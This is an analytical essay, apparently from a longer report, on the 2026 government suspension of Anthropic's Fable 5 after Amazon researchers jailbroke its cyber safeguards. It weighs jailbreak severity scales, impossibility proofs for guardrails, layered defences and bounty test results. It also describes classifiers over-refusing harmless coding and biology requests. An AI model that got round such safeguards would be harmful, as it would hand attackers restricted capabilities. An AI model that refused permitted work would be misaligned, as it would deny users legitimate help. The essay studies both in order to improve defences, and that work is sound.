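On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the US National Security Agency used Mythos to break into classified systems within hours.

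David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and the administration's former AI czar, set out the government's case on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said Fable's guardrails separate a consumer product from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. If the guardrails fail, anyone with an account has the tool that Anthropic had kept for trusted partners. Sacks added that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious.

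This argument is stronger than a general worry about jailbreaks because Anthropic had already conceded its main premise, that the public should not have those abilities, by keeping Mythos from the public. A suspension is also easier to undo than a theft of secrets or an attack on a power grid, since the government can lift it after two weeks. And if one partner's researchers found a way past the safeguards within days, someone else might soon find a worse one.

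The phrase "the guardrails fail" is the weak point in Sacks's argument, because a jailbreak may get a model to do one thing it should have refused while everything else stays blocked. The restricted capability becomes public only if the jailbreak unlocks much of what makes Mythos more dangerous than the models people can already use. Sacks's conclusion therefore depends on what the researchers got Fable to do.

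### The suspension and the return

The researchers worked for Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. On Friday 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that his staff had found a way to bypass Fable's guardrails. Sacks says that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Anthropic's published timeline includes no such request.

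The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

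The next day, Sacks wrote in a post quoted by Reece (2026) that the administration had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic turned down what he called a reasonable safety request. He said the government wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, when the government restored access for a set of US organisations on 26 June. That is consistent with Sacks's reasoning, since the government had approved the organisations that would use it and did not need to rely on guardrails to keep strangers out.

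The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce".

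The administration lifted the controls after accepting a fix for one known jailbreak technique and promises of cooperation, which is roughly what Sacks had asked for in his post. That same day, Anthropic was still telling customers to expect more jailbreaks of varying severity. So even in the one case where a government withheld a model over a jailbreak, the condition for its return was much weaker than zero jailbreaks.

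### What the jailbreak gave away

Anthropic maintains that the bypass exposed nothing unique to Mythos. Its staff gave the same task to weaker models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities Fable had found for Amazon. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

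If those tests are right, they answer Sacks, because an attacker who could get the same results from a free model gained nothing from jailbreaking Fable. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and has not published the report it was testing, and its description of that report changed slightly. On 12 June the company said it had seen a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It first mentioned the exploit code on 30 June, while still calling the whole episode routine defensive work. Yet after the model returned, Anthropic published a list of what Fable's classifiers are supposed to stop, which includes exploit development as a high-risk activity. The jailbreak may have been harmless in practice, but it seems to have gone somewhat further than the first statement suggested.

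Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, is the most useful outside witness because she read the report. She told Matteo Wong of The Atlantic (quoted in Willison, 2026) that IT specialists had asked Fable to help find and patch bugs in deliberately insecure code. The model refused one wording of the request but accepted another, and the specialists then did some further steps by hand. She thought the model was working as intended for defence. Moussouris says Anthropic was not paying her, but Anthropic did show her the report, and a company in its position would be unlikely to choose a reader it expected to be hostile.

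Other experts reached similar conclusions, apparently with less help from Anthropic. Ramkumar said that many cybersecurity specialists who had seen the report thought other models could do the same things and that the government had overreacted. Dozens of researchers and technology workers argued in an open letter that the restriction took the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. The letter is good evidence of professional opinion but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, since it is unclear how many signatories had read Amazon's findings.

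Anthropic also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would matter a great deal if CAISI had said it in its own name, because the Commerce Department had imposed the controls, but the judgement rests on Anthropic's word. The department could easily have contradicted a false report, so its silence is some evidence that the report is accurate. However, outsiders cannot see what CAISI tested or what it meant by "strong".

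The public case on the other side is weak. Sacks said he believed his account to be true after talking with people inside and outside government, so it is second-hand, and he gave no technical details. The NSA's reported success with Mythos is evidence of how dangerous the unrestricted model could be, but not of how much of that ability Amazon's technique unlocked. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, observed that the restriction meant to keep Fable from creating cyberattacks had been bypassed within days. Almost everyone would agree with that, but it doesn't establish how serious the bypass was.

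There may have been other reasons for the order. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The company was already suing the Pentagon after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, mentioned the restriction together with his department's break with Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not openly allege retaliation. Willison found that the fullest behind-the-scenes account, by Axios, relied on unnamed sources close to each side. The possibility of mixed motives does not weaken the argument about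 guardrails, but it makes the episode poor evidence of how a government would apply that argument to a company with which it had no dispute.

The jailbreak was probably minor, judging by the available evidence. Anthropic's critics have not named anything Fable did for Amazon that a weaker model could not do, and the people known to have read the report mostly side with the company. Officials may know more than they have published. If they do, the public cannot check whether withdrawing the model was justified, and other developers cannot learn from the withdrawal what would get their own models withdrawn.

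### A standard of zero jailbreaks

Anthropic objected that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would, if applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments". The objection looks sound. The company says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks that draw out some cyber information in specific circumstances, and AISI's results give no reason to doubt it. A milder rule that withheld only models with a universal jailbreak would still cover every system whose safeguards AISI had tested by December 2025. It would not have covered Fable 5, which the government withdrew even though nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for it and its defensive record was one of the best then available.

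A supporter of withholding could accept all this and reply that a halt is right if the models are dangerous enough. They could add that if safeguards cannot be made perfect, waiting for better ones is pointless and only withholding will do. A mathematical argument published that spring appears to support the claim about safeguards. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2025) argues that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat them. He works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST announced his proof on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable and three days before the controls.

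Vassilev treats a guardrail as a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of that statement. He also assumes that prompts can be any length. A policy must therefore forbid infinitely many prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt makes a longer one that is still forbidden. He then adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic.

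For any large number *n*, there are infinitely many forbidden prompts that only programs longer than *n* can print, because only finitely many programs are of length *n* or less and each prints at most one prompt. Suppose the checker could verify, for even one prompt, that only programs longer than *n* can print it. Then a program could go through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, stop at the first such proof the checker accepts, and print the prompt it is about. The only part of this program that depends on *n* is the number itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write, so for a large enough *n* the program is shorter than *n*. But it would print a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the claim for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

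Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof is missing a step. The fact that the checker cannot verify is about the shortest program that prints a prompt, whereas a guardrail has to decide whether the prompt is harmful. It can block a prompt without knowing anything about such programs. For example, no prompt evades a guardrail that blocks every prompt, though such a guardrail is useless.

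Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, set out a related result more carefully. They call a filter on a model's answers exact if it blocks everything the policy forbids and nothing else. If the model can produce any text, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. A ban on certain phrases meets this condition because a simple program can look for the phrases, even though infinitely many texts contain them. No exact filter exists for a ban on programs that would ever do something harmful when run, because a program can run harmlessly for any length of time before it does harm, and no algorithm can predict the outcome in every case. Any filter that blocks all the harmful programs must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones.

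Neither proof applies neatly to real systems. Real models have limits on output length, so only finitely many answers are possible. Amer and colleagues point out that an exact filter therefore exists in principle, though the theorem gives no way to build one. Vassilev offers a version of his proof for prompts of limited length, but it rests on the practical point, surely correct, that the limits are too large for any organisation to test every prompt that fits. AISI's record of breaking real systems is better evidence of how difficult it is to prevent jailbreaks than either proof.

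Even a flawless proof that a jailbreak exists would not show how much time or money it would take to find one. It might take an afternoon, or more money than any criminal has. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on how often a filter errs and does not establish the likelihood or cost of a successful attack. They show that for any pattern of ordinary use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks a permitted answer. It allows a long but finite list of the permitted answers that are likely to come up and blocks the rest, so it makes infinitely many errors, but customers would rarely encounter one.

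Attackers do not behave like ordinary users, so a low average error rate is little reassurance. Amer and colleagues give a simple formula for the risk attackers pose. If a share α of uses comes from attackers, who get past the filter with probability σ and then do at least λ in damage, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. As an invented example, suppose one use in a million comes from an attacker, one attack in a hundred succeeds, and each success does $100 million of damage. The expected loss is then $1 per use. Safeguards that cut the success rate to one in ten thousand would reduce it to one cent. The proofs show at most that σ may never reach zero for every attacker, and they do not determine the values of α, σ or λ.

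The case for withholding a model is strong when a jailbroken answer could lead to a catastrophe and the safeguards cannot make success rare enough. If the damage in the example were $10 trillion, as it might be for an engineered pandemic, even a success rate of one in ten thousand would mean an expected loss of $1,000 per use, and few uses of a chatbot are worth that much. But this case depends on estimates of the damage and of the attacker's chances, and knowing that a jailbreak exists adds very little to those estimates.

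Vassilev does not recommend withholding models either. He wants developers to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and plan to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He told NIST that the aim is "a state where the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), another impossibility result, concerns filters placed around a model that are meant to preserve its usefulness. It too warns that readers could wrongly conclude that defence is futile.

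### The release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI was preparing to release its GPT-5.6 models while Fable was offline. It held back the public release and chose a staggered one instead, which Techzine attributed to alarm at what had happened to Anthropic. Sol became generally available in July.

Sol was the worse case if judged by jailbreaks alone. Anthropic described Amazon's technique for jailbreaking Fable as narrow, and no universal jailbreak for Fable was known. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for Sol in every round of its cyber testing, and OpenAI released the model even though both organisations expected that more existed. A rule against releasing any model that can be jailbroken would have kept Sol off the market too.

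Several differences could explain the two decisions. The testers found Sol's jailbreaks before its public release, so OpenAI could fix them first, whereas Fable was already on sale when Amazon reported its bypass. According to Sacks, OpenAI did what the administration had wanted Anthropic to do. The government may also have thought that Mythos without safeguards was more dangerous than Sol without them, in which case the same vulnerability would matter more in Fable. Or the difference may have had more to do with the two companies' relations with the White House.

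The first explanation seems the most natural, and it implies a reasonable policy of letting outsiders attack a model before release and withholding it until the developer has fixed the jailbreaks they find. That policy would delay a release by weeks and would still let the public use a model with undiscovered jailbreaks. It also rewards developers for inviting testers in early instead of punishing them for what the tests find.

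### Grading jailbreaks by severity

The dispute over Fable lasted as long as it did partly because Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. When Anthropic brought the model back, it proposed a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

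The level depends on the same four factors as the Frontier Model Forum's later scale: added capability, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. If the jailbreak adds no capability beyond existing tools, scoring stops at zero. Otherwise, the scores are added to give a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer could not quickly fix the weakness.

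Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used piece of software. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw at that time, when no other tool could find it, would have counted as serious. Using a jailbreak to find Log4Shell today would score CJS-0, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because an attacker could now find the flaw with any security scanner.

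The Forum published version 1.0 of its own scale in November 2026, which combines the scores on the four criteria into a final rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware describes what the ends of each scale mean.

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | Abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
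| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt the method | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Very high spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

On this scale, Sacks was in effect claiming that Amazon's jailbreak deserved a three for capability gain, because it turned Fable into Mythos. Anthropic was claiming that it deserved a zero, because Haiku 4.5 could do the same work. The two sides could have settled this within days by giving the tasks to other models and comparing the results, and with a shared scale they would at least have known what to test.

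### Whether a score can tell a government when to act

Neither framework links a score to a government decision. Anthropic has committed to start deploying fixes immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, but it does not propose a level at which a model should come off the market. Software security has long had the same problem. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal with three established systems for software flaws: CVSS, which rates severity, EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw, and SSVC, which helps an organisation decide how to respond. The jailbreak frameworks cover severity and some of what bears on likelihood, but they have no equivalent of SSVC. Kumari, in *Explained*, reported that the Forum would take comments on its version until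 21 December, and the Forum has advised against relying on the ratings in the meantime.

Who does the scoring also matters. Moussouris and the administration read the same report and reached opposite views of how serious it was. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers already dispute the severity of jailbreaks FAR.AI reports and decide for themselves how long to take to fix them. A company whose product is at stake will lean towards low scores, and officials who have quarrelled with the company may lean towards high ones. A score could justify withdrawing a model only if someone independent had assigned it and published enough of the reasoning for others to check.

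A more basic difficulty is that the baseline moves. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense when deciding about one model, since suspending Fable would have achieved nothing if a free model could do the same work. But the existing tools include other companies' models with weaker safeguards. If one careless developer released a dangerous model that anyone could jailbreak, the same abilities in every later model would count as no gain, and the scores would fall even though the public was in more danger. A government that relied only on the scores might never see a reason to intervene. It would also need an absolute measure, such as whether the jailbroken model can complete a realistic attack on a defended network.

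Both frameworks grade jailbreaks that have already been found. A government deciding whether to allow a release has to account for those that nobody has found yet, so it needs to know how hard competent people have looked. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules specify a tolerated error rate, the conditions of use and the kind of attacker. Combined with the Forum's scale, this could give a workable test. For instance, a government might withhold a model if a skilled team, given fixed access and a fixed number of weeks, finds a jailbreak that scores three for both capability gain and scope. It might then allow the model's release once the same team can no longer find one in that time.

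Such a rule would probably not have affected Fable in June, given what is publicly known about Amazon's technique. It might well have delayed Sol, depending on how much time and inside information the rule gave AISI's team. The government would have to set those limits in advance and apply them to every company. Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute and through a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

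## The case for layered safeguards that raise an attacker's costs

Most AI developers conclude from AISI's finding that they should limit jailbreaks rather than withhold their models. They accept that some jailbreaks will always get through and try to make those narrow, hard to develop and short-lived. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust, so it relies on defence in depth, combining several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them. OpenAI applies the same idea to the steps an attacker must complete to do severe damage. A safeguard at a later step can stop someone who has got past an earlier one.

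*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues at Redwood Research, AISI and elsewhere, 2025) explains how a safeguard that people can break might still prevent harm. It considers a novice with less than $30,000 whose project needs *r* answers from the model and uses *Q* of them a day. Without safeguards, the project takes *r*/*Q* days. If getting those answers past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) extra days, the novice needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the same chance of success. With invented numbers, 60 answers at three a day take 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, only people willing to spend 60 days get the same chance of success.

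Expected annual harm is the number of attempts a year, times the damage from each success, times the average chance of success given how long people persist. Safeguards therefore reduce harm to the extent that would-be attackers give up. Nobody has good data on how long attackers persist, so Clymer and colleagues use expert estimates. They call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

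### What each layer adds

Refusal training is the first layer, and it handles plain requests much better than skilled attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested Claude on 10,000 jailbreak prompts that the company had generated, including many of the most effective known attacks, and Claude's own training blocked only 14% of them. When Anthropic added classifiers, the attacks' success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, so the second layer stopped about 95% of what the first had missed. The classifiers are separate systems, and Anthropic told SecurityWeek that talking the model out of its refusals does not switch them off.

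Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary between what a classifier blocks and what it allows so that some probably harmless requests are blocked. It calls these requests the safety margin. An attacker who pushes slightly past the boundary gets only material from the margin. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories to decide where the margin goes. Fable 5 should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as writing exploits. It blocks a large fraction of low-risk work, such as scanning public systems, and should allow benign tasks, such as debugging. The margin makes small classifier failures less serious, but it doesn't protect against a universal jailbreak, which gives the attacker access to the prohibited material.

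Account monitoring can catch attackers through their failed attempts. Most people who eventually find a jailbreak will have triggered the classifiers many times first, so the developer may already have enough evidence to act even if the system misses the successful attempt. In the design that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans them, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the police. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to come back under another name. Monitoring led Anthropic to a team of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies. But experts told The New York Times (reprinted in The Spokesman-Review) that monitoring is flawed too, because companies have to watch a huge volume of activity and are wary of barring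 legitimate customers.

Monitoring over time depends on data retention. A company that deletes each conversation when it ends cannot connect one innocent-looking question with another asked a week later, or search old conversations for a newly reported jailbreak to find out who else has used it. With retention, a developer can later detect attacks that every real-time safeguard missed. Customers give up some privacy, however, and a hospital or law firm may have good reasons to insist on deletion, in which case the developer loses this layer for that customer.

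Bug bounties and patching shorten the life of a jailbreak that has got past the other safeguards. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that pays for reports, buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay, and retrains its models against new attacks every 24 hours. Real companies are slower, and some attackers keep their discoveries secret to prevent fixes. Patches can also hinder useful work. In spring 2026 the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a simple way to make Claude attack a computer network. It still worked weeks later, and The New York Times noted that blocking it might also stop companies from testing their own defences.

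Some requests read the same whether they come from an attacker or a defender, so under vetted access the developer decides based on who is asking. Anthropic expects to keep blocking high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it can limit that work to people it knows, and OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for trusted defenders. Vetting lets the developer make the public model's classifiers stricter, because professionals can get vetted access instead. It does not add a barrier behind those classifiers, since a jailbreak of the public model can still reach the same underlying abilities. Vetting also creates accounts worth stealing, a risk illustrated by the White House's reported suspicions about access to Mythos.

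### How much a ban is worth

Developers care so much about limiting attempts because even an unlikely success becomes probable over enough tries. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past every safeguard. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the developer bans the account after 20 attempts, the probability falls to 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. To get the same protection without bans, the developer would have to improve its other safeguards until only about one attempt in 50,000 succeeded.

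The 2% figure applies only if a banned attacker doesn't come back. Someone who opens 50 accounts is back to 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance of success, so a ban's effect depends on how hard it is to get another account. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring that difficulty separately. The main team of testers keeps its accounts, but the developer adds time to the team's results whenever a real user would have been banned. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, which determines how much time to add.

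Attackers can also benefit from each other's attempts. If 100 people make 20 attempts each, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 86%. If that person publishes the method, everyone else can use it on the first try until the developer blocks it. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures. The automated technique that AISI announced in February 2026 also makes finding a jailbreak less laborious.

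Once a jailbreak is public, the risk depends on how fast the developer responds compared with how long the harmful project takes. In an example simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak appears and the risk takes three months to pass the chosen limit, so a developer that acts within one month is in time. The three months come from assumed inputs, and the argument works only for projects that need weeks or months of help. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't respond quickly enough to harms that take a few days. This is a serious gap in cybersecurity, where a stolen password or a working exploit can do damage immediately.

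The layers may also fail together. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the safeguards miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same attacks and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the share that gets past both is *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)). With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks in the example would get past both. The second layer would still stop almost half of what the first let through, but the pair would miss more than five times as many attacks as a developer would expect from multiplying the two rates.

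Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, mainly on Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected open-weight model, using 100 harmful requests and attacks that adapted to each defence. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, in large part because some requests were easy to get answered whatever the defence. One classifier provided nearly all the protection, cutting the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search effort, got past that classifier 19% of the time. Commercial systems have much better safeguards, so these percentages don't apply to them. But a developer that lists seven layers may in practice be depending on one, and only an attack on the whole system would reveal this.

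### Tests of classifier defences in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published tests of its classifiers, which it trains on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. It first tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, 183 outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none of them found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic then built a cheaper version, which added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

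In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration of its classifiers to the public for a week and invited people to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, and then four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The attackers had unusual advantages, because an automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. The result is therefore a fair measure of what one layer can do without patching.

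*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned classifier that judges each answer together with the request that prompted it. To cut running costs, the final version first checks every exchange with a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and needs very little compute. It sends only the suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier that needs more. Testers again had to find one method for eight questions, this time about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

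| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic refused | Computing cost of safeguards (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe followed by classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

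The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one serious attack took 30 hours to find. The clearest improvement is the fall in cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computing cost of running Claude Opus 4, so expense is no longer much of an excuse for a large company to go without. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the older classifiers in the table. The 87% drop that Anthropic advertises is measured against the 0.38% figure from 2025.

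No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Participants in the bounty programme didn't find one for the previous version either, if "universal" means answering all eight questions in detail. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. When a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, it therefore shows that one is hard for the participants to find, which is compatible with AISI's finding.

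Classifiers can also make a successful jailbreak less useful, because an attacker may have to distort the conversation to get past them. Two attacks of the kind that beat the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. Developers can't count on this, since the best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol barely affected the model's skill at cyber tasks.

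Anthropic gives two reasons to expect its safeguards to fail separately. It thinks an attacker will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its output, and the probe's judgements overlapped less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' did with each other. But it measured the overlap on about 7,000 recorded conversations in which nobody had been trying to fool that probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe also did well at first, scoring a random harmful request above a random harmless one 93% of the time, but it then blocked none of the attacks designed to fool it. Anthropic's evidence is stronger, because its probe reads many more layers of a much better model and its testers attacked the complete system, but it still comes from one company's test of one design.

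### What legitimate users pay

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, which most customers would never notice. According to an early Anthropic figure reported by Tech Jacks Solutions, Fable 5's classifiers diverted users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. The burden falls on people whose work resembles what the classifiers look for, such as virologists and security engineers, and neither average measures how often they are refused or diverted.

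The safeguards burdened biologists most. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because the alternative was to delay it for weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, which mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was not yet usable for professional research or drug development. A separate verification programme gives life scientists more permissive versions of some other Claude models.

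In June 2026, Anthropic accepted more false alarms elsewhere. The classifier that helped end the government's suspension of Fable 5 also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often, though the company didn't give a figure. Earlier that month, it apologised for restricting some AI-development requests without telling users. It made those safeguards visible and warned Fortune (2026) that people might see more false alarms while it refined them. OpenAI made a similar choice with Sol, whose cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Sol's users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

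Such refusals can reduce safety as well as convenience. OpenAI's testing suggests that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so refusing to help a defender may leave a flaw open to attackers. False alarms also accumulate as developers add layers. After testing seven safeguards individually, Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. Most of the seven added almost no protection. Developers should therefore drop layers that stop few additional attacks.

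### Who checks the results, and which attackers the layers stop

Critics can fairly object that developers evaluate their own safeguards. Outsiders attacked Anthropic's classifiers, but Anthropic wrote the questions, set the pass mark and decided which jailbreaks counted as universal. Clymer and colleagues want testers who have no shares in the company and earn large rewards for success. That would help, but their argument still relies on "expert assessment" at many points, and a developer that chose its own experts could choose optimistic ones. For the newest models, there are also independent results. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* supports the claim that Fable 5 and Sol resist known attacks, while AISI's repeated success against Sol shows that better-informed attackers who adapt their methods can still succeed. These results support the claim that layered safeguards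 make attacks harder, but they don't support any developer's estimate of the remaining risk.

A second objection is that the expensive protection covers only a few subjects. Davies found that other harmful material was far quicker to unlock than biological material on the same model. Developers can reply that they should spend most where a single success could kill the most people, and their recent work on cybersecurity shows that they are extending the protection. Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on this problem in the month before Fable 5's launch. But its cyber classifiers still leave out most fraud and scams. Separate classifiers block some of the subjects they leave out, but a person planning a scam still faces much weaker defences than one planning an epidemic. A company that makes the case for layers in biology therefore hasn't made it for its whole product.

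The objection about states is harder to answer. The longest search for a universal jailbreak that Cunningham and colleagues report took 100 hours. At a hypothetical rate of $300 an hour, that is $30,000, which would use up the budget of Clymer's novice but is trivial for a government. A state can also supply false identities and keep the jailbreaks it finds secret, which weakens both bans and bounties. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and it thinks the raw capabilities of frontier models could accelerate them, even though governments have their own experts and might need a chatbot less.

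Against such an attacker, layers mainly offer a chance of detection. Anthropic caught the Chinese hackers, but only after they had begun using Claude against their targets. Clymer and colleagues limit their argument to novices, and developers would do well to limit theirs too. If a model could give a government's weapons programme help unavailable elsewhere, adding a few dozen hours to the search for a jailbreak would not justify releasing it.

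## The case that closed models protect little more than open ones

The main safety argument for keeping a model's weights private is that classifiers, account bans and patches all depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. AISI's finding appears to weaken this argument. If closed models are safer because of these safeguards, and testers get past the safeguards of every model they try, then keeping a model closed adds little safety. Publishing the weights, however, lets outsiders study a model and lets customers run it without depending on a few large companies. On this view, governments should stop treating closed models as the safe choice.

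The best-known advocates of open models make most of this argument without relying on jailbreaks. Writers who start from jailbreaks have more often concluded that open models are more dangerous than closed ones.

### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that an open release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what closed models and older technology already make possible. By that standard, a model that only repeats what is in any chemistry textbook adds no risk, even if its answer looks alarming.

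Their framework has six steps, which they applied to the threat of criminals using models to find flaws in software. The analyst first describes the threat precisely, including who would carry it out. The second step is to assess the risk that exists without open models (criminals already have automated tools for finding flaws), and the third is to assess existing defences, such as companies searching their own products for flaws and releasing fixes. After these three steps, the analyst looks for evidence that open models make things worse. The fifth step is to consider how easily people could defend against any added risk, perhaps with the same models. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, so that critics can see where they disagree.

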